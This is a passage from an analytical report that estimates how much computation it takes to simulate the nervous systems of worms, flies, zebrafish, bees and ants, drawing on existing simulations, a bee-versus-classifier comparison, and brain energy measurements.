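If worm neurons each do many jobs, the number of synapses limits how far this can raise the estimate. A neuron with 25 synapses can't do more than about 25 separate computations on its inputs. If every synapse in the worm had its own very simple neuron model at 1,000 FLOP/s, the total would be 7.5 × 10^6 FLOP/s, far below the 3.6 × 10^8 for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons. So the total need not be anywhere near 10^12 FLOP/s.

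The worm is also the easiest animal in which to test how much detail is necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest building a model at the highest possible resolution and then removing detail until the results change noticeably. OpenWorm has a standard that could be used to judge this. It requires the simulated worm's speed, posture and other features of its movement to stay within 15% of recordings from real worms. Movement alone would be too narrow a test, since Larson's worry is about how the worm behaves across many different conditions. But if a model with 302 very simple neurons passed in all of those conditions, 3 × 10^5 FLOP/s plus the computation for the synapses would be enough.

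## What existing simulations of small nervous systems cost to run

Computers can already run models of whole small nervous systems. To compare how much computation these models need, we need to know the FLOP for each second of the animal's time, which may take more or less than a second to compute. If a machine doing 10^9 FLOP/s takes ten seconds to simulate one second of a worm's life, the model needs 10^10 FLOP per simulated second, so running it in real time would take a machine doing 10^10 FLOP/s.

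### Two simulated worms

The default version of c302, OpenWorm's simulated nervous system, has 302 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and 95 muscle cells, all updated every 0.05 milliseconds, or 20,000 times per second. Each neuron has six changing quantities: its voltage, its calcium level and four variables for how far its channels are open. Izhikevich's count of 120 operations per step is for a model with four changing quantities, so it is slightly low for these neurons. Using his count, the neurons take 302 × 120 × 20,000, or about 7 × 10^8 FLOP/s.

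The synapses probably take more computation than the neurons. Updating c302's equation for a graded synapse takes about 25 operations, ten of them for an exponential. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the worm's original wiring diagram has about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 from neurons to muscles, and 600 gap junctions. (These add up to 7,600, which may explain Cotra's figure of 7,500.) Updating 7,000 chemical synapses 20,000 times per second takes 3.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and the gap junctions add very little. The total, including the neurons, is about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. If the program merges all the contacts between two cells into one synapse, the total is lower, but it is still at least 7 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which the neurons alone require.

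Even the lower figure is about 700 times the middle estimate of 10^6 FLOP/s for the worm, mainly because c302's time step is so short that it updates each synapse 20,000 times per second, while the middle estimate assumes 30. OpenWorm's design document gives no run time, but 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s is only 1/25,000 of the peak speed of the V100 graphics processor. Simulating the worm's body, which OpenWorm builds from about 100,000 particles, takes additional computation that shouldn't be counted in the nervous system's figure.

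c302 has a long list of tests to pass. A neuron's resting voltage should be within 5 millivolts of electrical recordings, but about 121 types of worm neuron have no such recordings. The pattern of correlations between neurons should itself correlate at more than 0.5 with the pattern in calcium recordings of about 189 cells. These are targets, not results, and in February 2026 OpenWorm still listed the scripts for scoring the worm's movement as ones that might not exist yet. The simulated sensory neurons also receive generic injected currents instead of responding to smells or touch. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* is blunt about the project, judging that it has made no substantial progress in ten years toward a truly scientific whole-brain simulation, for lack of data.

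BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, does connect the worm's senses to its movements. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes and synapse models. It has only 136 neurons, but divides each into compartments less than two micrometers long and uses 14 types of ion channel. A fiber 200 micrometers long would need at least 100 such compartments. If that is typical of its neurons, the model has 13,600 compartments. At the Hodgkin-Huxley rate of 1.2 million FLOP/s per compartment, simulating them takes 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The extra channel types could raise this to about 10^11 FLOP/s.

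The simulated worm crawls toward an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation of its body and surroundings runs in real time at 30 frames per second, but the simulation of its neurons may run more slowly. The researchers checked five neurons against electrical recordings and assigned parameters to the rest by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a fairly loose fit even though it was measured on the same data used to adjust the synapses.

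OpenWorm rejected such models for all 302 neurons partly because they needed too much computation. But even with 100 compartments per neuron, they would need 3.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of a V100's peak. The difficulty may be slow software, or the need to run the model thousands of times while fitting it. The figures here cover only running a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate the computation for fitting because it varies too much between projects.

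Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead without modeling the worm's biology. Judging by how the error fell with more data, predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks have no senses or muscles, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show that they could do what a worm's nervous system does.

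### The fruit fly's whole brain

The best-known model of the adult fly brain, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, connects about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons according to the connectome. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the resulting firing rates and rhythms matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. But most of the simulated brain was silent during the feeding test, and the model doesn't reproduce flight, learning or courtship.

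Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond, so the fly's neurons take between 6 × 10^8 and 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s. The computation for synapses depends on how the program is written. If it does 10 FLOP each time a spike arrives, and each synapse receives one spike per second, the fly's 54.5 million synapses take about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. If it instead updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, at 5 FLOP per update, they take 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Two programs could therefore make the same predictions about the fly while differing in computation by a factor of several hundred or more.

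Schons puts a simple neuron at one to ten million operations per second, or between 1.4 × 10^11 and 1.4 × 10^12 for a fly, and says gaming hardware can handle this. He also says a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 such neurons. At his rate, they would need at least 2 × 10^9 operations per second, much more than a chip of that decade could do, so he presumably doesn't mean in real time.

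Two earlier fly models show that simulating neurons in more detail can add little predictive power. Before the connectome was available, Huang and colleagues (2019) and Higuchi and colleagues (2022) each simulated about 15% of the fly's neurons, guessing many of the connections from the cells' shapes and positions. Huang's group used integrate-and-fire neurons, which take about 10^8 FLOP/s for 20,000 neurons. Higuchi's group used the more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which take about 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the same number. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that both models had limited power to predict what particular neurons do, because the wiring was incomplete.

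Specialized chips can avoid much of the work of updating idle synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, more of each than a fly's brain. The brain still might not fit on it, because the chip has 256 synapses for each neuron and the average fly neuron has 390. Merging the contacts between each pair of neurons and dropping the weakest connections would bring the average down to about 20 per neuron, but some neurons have far more. Chips that handle spikes as events also have no natural speed in FLOP/s, so their results are hard to compare with the other figures.

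In 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have gone further than Shiu's model by using a fly connectome to drive a physically simulated body. Its co-founder described the work in an interview summarized in TBPN's *Dr. Alex Wissner-Gross on the first multi-behavior fruit fly brain upload* (2026). Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* calls the result "the first digital animal" and reports that it has 139,255 neurons and 50 million connections. The company was raising money at the time, and Shiu holds equity in it.

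The size of the model matches the connectome, so simulating the brain would probably take about as much computation as Shiu's model. It is much harder to judge whether the model behaves like a fly. A program has to turn the activity of simulated neurons into movements of simulated legs, and if that program already generates the walking movements, the simulated brain may control only when the fly starts walking and which way it turns. A convincing test would compare the simulated fly's behavior with that of real flies in situations the modelers hadn't used, and then compare the effects of silencing particular neurons in both.

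### Partial models of the zebrafish larva

Schons lists the zebrafish larva among the animals for which basic models of all the neurons exist, but most of the models described in the longer report he co-wrote are much narrower. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in brainstem circuits that control the eyes. Their linear rate model represents each neuron's firing rate as a single number. It used one fish's wiring to correctly predict how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish.

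At 100 updates per second and 2 FLOP per synapse, this model takes 1.5 × 10^7 FLOP/s. Scaling this by volume to the whole brain gives about 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s. That is probably too low, because the same scaling gives only 2.5 million synapses for the whole larva, well below the 40 million or more estimated from synapse densities in other animals. The reconstruction presumably missed many synapses with partners outside the sample.

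A model called simZFish uses even fewer units, each representing the average firing rate of a population of neurons. With a simulated body and two cameras for eyes, it reproduces how a zebrafish larva swims to hold its position when the scene around it moves. A robot running the same controller held its place in flowing water. So a tiny program can be enough to reproduce one behavior of an animal with 100,000 neurons.

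The closest thing to a whole-brain model is a machine-learning program by Immer and colleagues (2025) that predicts the next frames of a video of brain activity. The video covers about 70,000 neurons in one fish at one frame per second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. The program's predictions were most accurate over short periods. It doesn't model the fish's body or how what the fish sees affects its brain.

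### Estimated requirements by species

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate the computation needed to run two standard kinds of model. The simple one has integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The detailed one has Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. Neither can form lasting memories, and both omit neuromodulators and glia. They conclude that a modern graphics processor could simulate the worm or the fly, while the mouse would need a small cluster. They leave out the zebrafish larva because they couldn't find a reliable synapse count.

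The table applies these two models to the neuron and synapse counts used earlier, assuming 40,000 FLOP/s per simple neuron, 6 million FLOP/s per detailed neuron, and 5 FLOP per synapse update. In the first two rows, the program updates every synapse 10,000 times per second. In the last two, each synapse receives one spike per second, and the program does 10 FLOP for each spike.

| Model | Worm, FLOP/s | Fruit fly, FLOP/s | Mouse, FLOP/s |
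|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neurons, constant synapse updates | 4 × 10^8 | 2.7 × 10^12 | 10^16 |
| Detailed neurons, constant synapse updates | 2 × 10^9 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 10^16 |
| Simple neurons, synapses updated on spikes | does not apply | 6 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Detailed neurons, synapses updated on spikes | does not apply | 8 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^14 |

The spike-driven rows don't apply to the worm's graded synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues still give a spike-driven estimate for the worm, which is far lower than their estimate for constant updates.

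The table may also explain why the same project has two very different figures for the mouse brain. The full report gives 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^14 in total, while the web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives 5 to 10 × 10^15. A mouse neuron has about 3,000 synapses, and updating all of them 10,000 times per second takes at least 30 million FLOP/s. The lower figure therefore can't include constant updates, but the higher one is consistent with them.

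Memory limits a mouse simulation more than arithmetic does. At 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, the model needs one to two terabytes, while the largest graphics processor that Zanichelli and colleagues consider holds 288 gigabytes. One such processor could do 10^14 FLOP/s, but holding the model in memory would take four to eight of them. Schons estimates a total of about 20 processors for the simplest neurons.

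### The mouse cortex and a supercomputer's peak speed

Processors in a large simulation spend much of their time waiting for data. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown roughly 3-fold, memory speed 1.6-fold, and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. A machine can therefore run a brain model at far below its peak speed.

The largest recent animal simulation is a model of the mouse cortex run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes the machine as able to do quadrillions of calculations per second. That is the machine's peak speed, not what a mouse's cortex needs. Calculating the model's FLOP/s requires multiplying the peak by the share of the machine the researchers used, the fraction of peak speed they reached, and the number of seconds each simulated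 second took.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of biological time, at 1/120 of real speed. Assuming a peak of 10^13 FLOP/s per processor, the machine could have done 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in the time it took to simulate one second. The model had an average of 600 synapses per neuron. Updating them all every 0.1 milliseconds would take about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP per simulated second, and updating them only on spikes would take about 4 × 10^15, including the neurons. The peak-speed figure would therefore overstate the computation the model needs by a factor of between 7 and 4,000.

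### What a simulation can prove about the animal

| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | FLOP/s for real time (derived) | Behavior or activity matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c302, worm | 302 | Hodgkin-Huxley | 7 × 10^8 to 4 × 10^9 | Muscle waves as in crawling, with an imposed rhythm |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | Hodgkin-Huxley, many compartments | 2 × 10^10 to 10^11 | Zigzag crawling toward a chemical |
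| Shiu's fly | about 140,000 | Integrate-and-fire | 10^9 to 3 × 10^12 | Responses to sugar, feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish brainstem | about 3,000 | Linear rate | 1.5 × 10^7 | Responses to eye position |

c302 doesn't show that 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s is enough for a worm, because nobody has shown that it can do everything a worm does. Some of what it lacks could take more computation to add. Zanichelli and colleagues note that no worm simulation yet accounts for neuropeptides. They also cite an experiment in which researchers measured how signals pass between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, by activating neurons with light and watching the others respond. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, because some of them travel outside synapses.

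BAAIWorm also does not show that a worm needs 10^10 FLOP/s. Its compartments under two micrometers and 14 types of channel were design choices, and a much simpler model might crawl just as well. Removing the neurons' branches disrupted activity across the network and made the simulated worm worse at moving forward, but the model had been fitted with the branches in place. Fitting a model with one compartment per neuron from scratch might produce other settings that work.

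A partly successful model can set an upper bound for the task it performs. If Shiu's fly model correctly reproduces the fly's response to sugar, a few billion FLOP/s is enough for that response, and probably far more than enough, since most of the brain is silent. That bound may not hold for flying or courtship, which might need graded signals or neuromodulators that the model leaves out.

Faster computers won't settle much of this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Different settings of a model can often produce the same recorded activity, and a more detailed model has more settings to get wrong. To find the right settings, modelers need to activate and silence individual neurons as well as record them.

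The FLOP/s needed to run a validated worm model in real time would be an upper bound for the worm, at least over the range of behavior tested. To be validated, the model would have to behave like a real worm in conditions its makers hadn't used for fitting, including after damage to particular neurons. Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed a similar standard for animals in general, an "embodied Turing test" in which a virtual animal's behavior must be indistinguishable from the real one's.

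Its makers could then simplify it step by step, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, refitting it after each change. Each simpler version that still passed would lower the upper bound, while a failure might only mean that the model was poorly fitted. The tests should also use the wiring of several worms. As many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so a model that works with only one wiring diagram is probably more fragile than the animal.

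If a version with 30 synapse updates per second and very simple neurons passed, the bound would fall to about 10^6 FLOP/s, still a hundred times Cotra's figure. The result would be less informative about insects and fish because they rely much more on spikes.

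## Checks from task performance, energy and recorded activity

Nobody has yet validated a simulation of a whole animal, so estimates of an animal's FLOP/s need other checks. One can compare the animal with a program that does one of the same tasks, estimate FLOP/s from the energy the animal's brain uses, or measure how complicated its recorded neural activity is.

### Bees and an image classifier

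In her 2020 report, Cotra claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor tested this with few-shot image classification, sorting new images into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. She chose this task mainly because researchers had studied it in both bees and machines.

Her bee results come from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze, passed a sample image on a wall, and entered a chamber from which it could see four more images. Each had a tube beside it, but only the tube by the matching image led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice. They kept moving the correct image so that bees couldn't memorize its position, and checked that bees weren't finding the sugar by smell.

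For three days, bees practiced matching a sample photograph to an identical one among four choices, which showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Each bee made about 80 rewarded visits. In the hardest test, the four choices were new photographs, and the bee had to pick the one of the same kind as the sample. Bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, although they had not been trained to match by category.

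The bees also scored about 60% when the answer was an exact copy, so difficulty learning the categories probably didn't limit their scores. Shor suspects that their eyesight did, and estimates that each image appeared to the bee at a resolution of about 20 × 20 pixels, which is very blurry for a landscape.

For the machine, Shor chose an image classifier that Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one example of each of five categories, it classified new 32 × 32 pixel images with 72.8% accuracy. The classifiers she found listed in December 2020 scored from about 70% to 90%, and she took the least accurate one because its score was closest to the bees'. Choosing among five categories is harder than choosing among four, so she adjusted the bees' score with a simple model in which a classifier is a set of yes-or-no detectors with the same error rate. On that model, 60% with four categories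 corresponds to about 55% with five.

She then estimated the computation for one choice. She started from her figure of 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the whole bee brain and counted only the mushroom bodies, which hold about a third of the neurons. That leaves about 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP over five seconds. She estimated that the classifier uses 2 × 10^7 FLOP per image, a thousandth as much.

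### Weak steps in the comparison

The five-second figure is close to a guess. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how long a choice took, but their tests lasted ten minutes, with about two visits per bee. With around ten bees, that is 30 seconds per visit, including any gap between bees. Shor assumed that the decision took a small part of that time. Using one second would reduce the bee's total to 4 × 10^9 FLOP, and using the full 30 seconds would raise it to 1.2 × 10^11.

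It's also unclear how much of the brain to count. The mushroom bodies matter for learning, but the bee's optic lobes handle the earlier stages of vision, which the classifier also has to do. Counting the whole brain gives 6.5 × 10^10 FLOP. But most of what the brain does in those five seconds may be unrelated to the choice. Carlsmith guessed that people use 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. If the same share applies to the mushroom bodies, as Shor suggests it might, the bee's total falls to between 6 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^9 FLOP, or 3 to 100 times the classifier's.

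The classifier's figure may be less accurate than the bee's. Shor started from an estimate of 5 × 10^8 FLOP for an 18-layer network working on 112 × 112 pixel images, and scaled it down for fewer layers and pixels. She wrote that working directly from the network's design would probably be more accurate, but she didn't know how to do that. Her scaling ignores the width of the layers (the number of features each one computes). Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic.

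A common 12-layer design for this kind of task has four groups of three layers, with 64, 160, 320 and 640 features. It needs about 5 × 10^8 FLOP for a 32 × 32 image, counting each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. If Lee's classifier has this design, Shor's thousand-fold gap shrinks to about 40-fold. The gap also depends on how many images are counted. Her figure is for a single new image, after the network has processed the examples, while a bee in the maze had to look at a sample and four choices.

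Some differences between the tasks favor the classifier and others favor the bees. Two of the bees' four categories were flowers that look much alike, and Shor had the impression that the classifier's images were easier to tell apart at low resolution. The classifier's designers had also optimized it for few-shot classification, while the bees had practiced only exact matching. But each bee made about 28 visits during the test and kept receiving sugar for correct answers, so the bees may have learned some of the new images. The researchers tried to limit this learning by testing in short bouts, separated by more of the original training.

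A commenter on the post objected that Shor's comparison uses the computation needed to run the classifier, when most of the resources go into training it. This is a fair point about the resources needed to build AI, but it matters less for a bee's FLOP/s, which also measures computation during operation.

### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the classifier does only one job. A program built for a single task should need less computation than an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge distance, and they can probably recognize a wider range of images than the classifier can. They may also recognize the right image but go elsewhere because they want something else, so a bee that recognizes it 90% of the time might land on it only 60% of the time.

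Shor had already said that this factor probably biases her comparison against bees more than any other, but she didn't know how to correct for it. Shah guessed at a correction of about 50, which reduces the thousand-fold gap to 20-fold. The 20 was his estimate, presented as a wild guess, of how many times less computation a transformative AI would need than a human brain. He expected that AI to be much broader than an image classifier, so the gap should be smaller. If the classifier needs 5 × 10^8 FLOP, a 50-fold correction would remove the gap in Shor's comparison.

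Shor concluded that her result broadly supported Cotra's approach, because a factor of 1,000 isn't much larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's human estimate. Applying the factor directly to Cotra's forecast moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, but Shor advised moving it only to 2045.

The classifier is now dated, and its task probably takes less computation than it did in 2019. Another commenter noted that engineers could already cut the arithmetic in such networks by a factor of ten or more with little loss of accuracy. More efficient classifiers would widen the gap without adding any information about bees.

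Lee's classifier sorts small images about as well as a bee using less than 10^10 FLOP per choice. A whole bee could still need 10^10 FLOP/s, because it also has to fly, navigate and find food. The spike-based estimate would have been harder to defend if the best networks had needed 10^13 FLOP to match the bees, because then either bees would be extraordinarily efficient or the estimate would be far too low.

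### Computation per joule

A brain's energy use gives a check on the whole animal rather than one task. The human brain runs on about 20 watts (joules per second), so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. If an insect's brain does the same amount of computation per joule, multiplying its power in watts by this figure gives an estimate in FLOP/s. The 20-watt figure is accurate enough for this purpose, since *Synapses* gives the human brain's oxygen use as about 49 milliliters per minute, which works out to about 17 watts.

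Few researchers have measured how much power an insect's brain uses. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* (Perl, Coto and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for 11 species. The researchers removed each brain intact, put it in a small well of liquid containing sugar, and recorded how fast it used up the oxygen. Each milliliter of oxygen corresponds to about 20.4 joules. The readings usually stayed stable for about an hour, which suggests that the brains weren't quickly dying. In *Pogonomyrmex rugosus*, a 0.229-milligram brain used 1.64 microwatts.

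At the human rate of computation per joule, 1.64 microwatts would support about 8 × 10^7 FLOP/s. The spike-based method gives about 10^9 FLOP/s, or 12 times as much, using the fruit fly's 390 synapses per neuron and Shor's middle values. It assumes this brain has about 90,000 cells, based on the density used for the earlier ant count, 400,000 cells per milligram.

The published measurements don't give a usable power for the honeybee brain. *Brain energy metabolism as an underlying basis of slow and fast cognitive phenotypes in honeybees* (Tait, Chicco and Naug, 2024) reports the oxygen use of bee brains, but its main measure is the most oxygen that mitochondria, the structures in cells that release energy from food, can use when supplied with plenty of fuel. They may normally run well below that limit. *Acute Imidacloprid Exposure Alters Mitochondrial Function in Bumblebee Flight Muscle and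 Brain* (Sargent, Ebanks and colleagues, 2021) reports measurements on brains that were ground up first, which stops the neurons from signaling.

Measurements from ants give a rough estimate of the power a honeybee's brain uses. *P. rugosus* brains used about 7 microwatts per milligram, and the smaller brains of *P. occidentalis* used about 15. The human brain uses about 14. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, so at these rates it would use 7 to 15 microwatts.

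We can estimate the energy use of a fruit fly's brain from that of its whole body. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* gives the oxygen use of a resting blowfly as 2.6 cubic millimeters per milligram per hour, or about 15 microwatts per milligram. A fruit fly weighs roughly a milligram, so it would use about 15 microwatts at rest. In Perl's ants, the brain used 6% to 38% of the body's resting energy, and the same shares would give the fly's brain between 1 and 6 microwatts. This estimate is probably somewhat low, because smaller animals tend to use more energy per milligram.

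The worm's figure comes from a simulation in *Power consumption during forward locomotion of C. elegans* (Jenderny, Ochs and Hövel, 2024), which represented 279 of the worm's neurons as an electrical circuit and calculated the power each part used while the simulated worm crawled. An average synapse used 0.82 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and an average gap junction used 0.3. Together, the 2,005 synapses and 1,028 gap junctions used about 2 nanowatts. The neurons' ion channels used far more, so 2 nanowatts is a minimum for the simulated network. Because they lacked electrical recordings, the researchers had to assign each neuron one of three generic types.

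| Brain | Power | FLOP/s at the human rate per joule | Earlier middle estimate, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvester ant | 1.64 µW, measured | 8 × 10^7 | 10^9 |
| Fruit fly | 1 to 6 µW, from resting body | 4 × 10^7 to 3 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^9 |
| Honeybee | 7 to 15 µW, scaled from ants | 4 × 10^8 to 8 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^10 |
| Worm | more than 2 nW, simulated | more than 10^5 | 9 × 10^5 |

The energy-based estimates for all three insects are about 5 to 40 times lower than the spike-based ones. Most of the difference comes from the term for firing decisions in the spike-based estimates. The synapse term alone is about 10^8 FLOP/s for the ant and 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP/s for the fly, both close to their energy-based estimates. For the bee, it is 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s assuming a billion synapses, or 7 × 10^8 FLOP/s using the lower count of 230 million.

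Shor's middle values include 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions, whatever the neuron's size. A human neuron uses about 200 picowatts and an ant neuron about 18, so the ant neuron would do the same computation for firing decisions with about a tenth of the energy. Small neurons may do more computation per joule, or neurons with few synapses may need a simpler model. Energy measurements can't distinguish between these explanations.

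### Energy and the insect firing rate

The ant measurements also help estimate the average firing rate in insects, which recordings left very uncertain. Lennie calculated that the human brain's normal energy supply can't sustain an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron. An ant neuron gets about a tenth as much energy as a human neuron.

If a spike's energy is again proportional to the number of synapses it reaches, the same limit for an ant neuron with 390 synapses is 0.4 to 4 spikes per second. A bee's neurons would have a similar limit if its brain uses 7 to 15 microwatts.

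This makes an average of 25 spikes per second very unlikely for the bee's brain, and so also the estimate of 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP/s that relies on it. An average of 5 is also doubtful, but harder to exclude. The brains Perl measured sat in a dish and received no signals from the eyes or antennae, so they may have used less energy than a brain in a foraging ant. Insect axons are also short, so each spike would use less energy than the calculation assumes. An average of 25 would be possible only if both errors were large.

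### Why efficiency may differ in small brains

Even among closely related ants, Perl and colleagues found that brains in the species with the smallest workers used about ten times as much energy per milligram as those in the species with the largest. The *P. occidentalis* brain has half the mass of the *P. rugosus* brain but uses slightly more power. If both brains have the same density of neurons, an estimate of computation based on neuron count would be twice as high for *P. rugosus*, while one based on energy use would be about the same for both.

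One possible reason is that very small insects keep their axons at the expense of supporting cells, so more of the brain consists of tissue that uses a lot of energy. Another is that small ants do much the same work as large ones, such as foraging, navigating and defending territory, and may need more signaling per milligram of brain to do it. In that case, the extra energy would support extra computation. But the pattern also follows ancestry. Species on more recent branches of the family tree had lower rates, which Perl and colleagues interpret as evolution toward brains that use less energy. If those brains do the same work, they get more computation per joule.

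Speed and accuracy also affect the energy needed. Tait and colleagues explain that a neuron's energy use rises faster than the information it can transmit, so a fast, precise neuron uses more energy per bit than a slow, noisy one. A nervous system can also reduce noise by averaging the signals of several neurons, but then it has to power all of them. An animal that can tolerate slow or noisy signals could therefore process more information per joule. Among the bees they studied, larger brains had a lower capacity for energy use per milligram.

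The estimate for the human brain adds more uncertainty than any of this. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives between 5 × 10^11 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, which puts the ant anywhere from about 10^6 to 10^10 FLOP/s. Energy use alone therefore can't rule out the middle spike-based estimates for insects, but it gives more reason to doubt the highest ones. If a honeybee's brain uses 7 to 15 microwatts, the upper estimate of 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP/s would require at least 14 times as much computation per joule as the top of the human range. That is physically possible, but it would need some explanation.

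The worm's simulated power use of 2 nanowatts suggests more than 10^5 FLOP/s, over ten times Cotra's estimate of 10,000. This is weak evidence that her figure is too low, since it depends on a simulation and on the human rate of computation per watt. At the bottom of the human range, 2 nanowatts would correspond to only 1,000 FLOP/s.

### How complicated the worm's neural activity is

Li, Leifer and Wolpert (2025), in *Measuring amount of computation done by C.elegans using whole brain neural activity*, tried to measure computation from recordings of neural activity, without choosing a task or counting synapses. They reasoned that the more computation a system does, the more complex a statistical model must be to reproduce its activity. Their measure uses both the model's complexity and the size of its errors. If the complexity is fixed, larger errors indicate more computation.

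They recorded most of the neurons in the worm's head with a fluorescent calcium indicator, taking six three-dimensional images per second. They then fitted a model with a small number of hidden variables, from which it reconstructs the activity of all the recorded neurons. Writing z for the hidden variables, the model has the form

dz = f(z, t) dt + g(z, t) dW

Here f describes how the hidden variables tend to change, and g scales the random disturbance dW. Neural networks learn f and g from the recording. Adding hidden variables makes the model more complex and usually reduces its errors until it starts to fit noise.

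Before using the method on worms, the researchers tested it on systems with a known order of complexity. One was the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that can settle to a steady state or behave chaotically depending on one setting. The others were cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbors. Some automata quickly go blank, others repeat, and a few can in principle carry out any computation. The researchers tried four kinds of model, and only the one with hidden variables evolving over time ranked all four classes of automata correctly.

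Models of freely moving worms needed more hidden variables than models of worms paralyzed with a drug. When the researchers split the recordings into 15-second pieces, errors were largest during reversing and turning, smaller during forward crawling, and smallest during immobility. They suggest that forward crawling is the worm's default and needs less processing than a reversal.

A worm's movement can blur the images, which could make its neural activity look more complicated than it is. To check for this, the researchers used worms with a fluorescent protein that doesn't respond to calcium, so any changes in brightness came from movement or the camera. The errors were much smaller in these worms, and extra hidden variables barely reduced them. Blurring is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between moving and paralyzed worms.

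The measure may capture unpredictability rather than computation. The activity of a neuron that fired at random would be hard to reconstruct even though the neuron did nothing useful, and the control with the other protein can't detect randomness in the neurons themselves. The drug used to stop the muscles may also have changed the neurons' activity directly.

Li and colleagues claim only to rank amounts of computation, and they stress that the results depend on which kind of model one fits. Their measure doesn't give a figure in FLOP/s, or even a ratio between two amounts of computation, since an error twice as large doesn't mean twice as much computation. Counting the FLOP needed to run the fitted model would give only the computation needed to reproduce one recording. The model doesn't take in smells or touch, or drive any muscles.

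The ranking can still be used to test an assumption about how computation varies with behavior. The time-step estimate updates every synapse at a fixed rate, so it gives the same FLOP/s for a crawling worm as for a paralyzed one. Li and colleagues describe activity in the paralyzed worms as slower and sparser, so a program that updated only the synapses whose inputs had changed would probably do less computation for a paralyzed worm than for a moving one. A computer matching the worm in real time would still need to be fast enough for reversals and turns, if those are its most demanding behaviors.

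## Whether the human-brain methods scale down

A quick way to estimate an animal's FLOP/s is to scale down the human figure in proportion to the size of the animal's nervous system, measured in neurons or synapses. The choice of measure hardly affects the estimate for a mouse, but it changes the estimate for a worm about 150-fold.

### Dividing the human figure by neurons and by synapses

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 12,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, a mouse with 70 million neurons needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a honeybee with a million needs about 10^10, a fruit fly with 139,255 needs 1.6 × 10^9, and a worm with 302 needs 3.5 × 10^6.

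The human brain also has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The logarithmic midpoint, 3.2 × 10^14, gives about 3.2 FLOP/s per synapse. At that rate, the mouse's 2.2 × 10^11 synapses need 7 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a billion synapses in the bee need 3 × 10^9, the fly's 54.5 million need 1.7 × 10^8, and the worm's 7,500 need 2.4 × 10^4.

For any animal, the ratio of the neuron-based estimate to the synapse-based one is the number of synapses per human neuron divided by the number per neuron in that animal. On these counts, a human neuron has about 3,700 synapses and a worm neuron about 25, so the neuron-based estimate for the worm is about 150 times the synapse-based one. This gap follows from anatomy alone, so it isn't evidence for either estimate. Cotra's 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode is a bit less than half the synapse-based estimate and about 1/350 of the neuron-based one.

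### Why firing decisions take over in small brains

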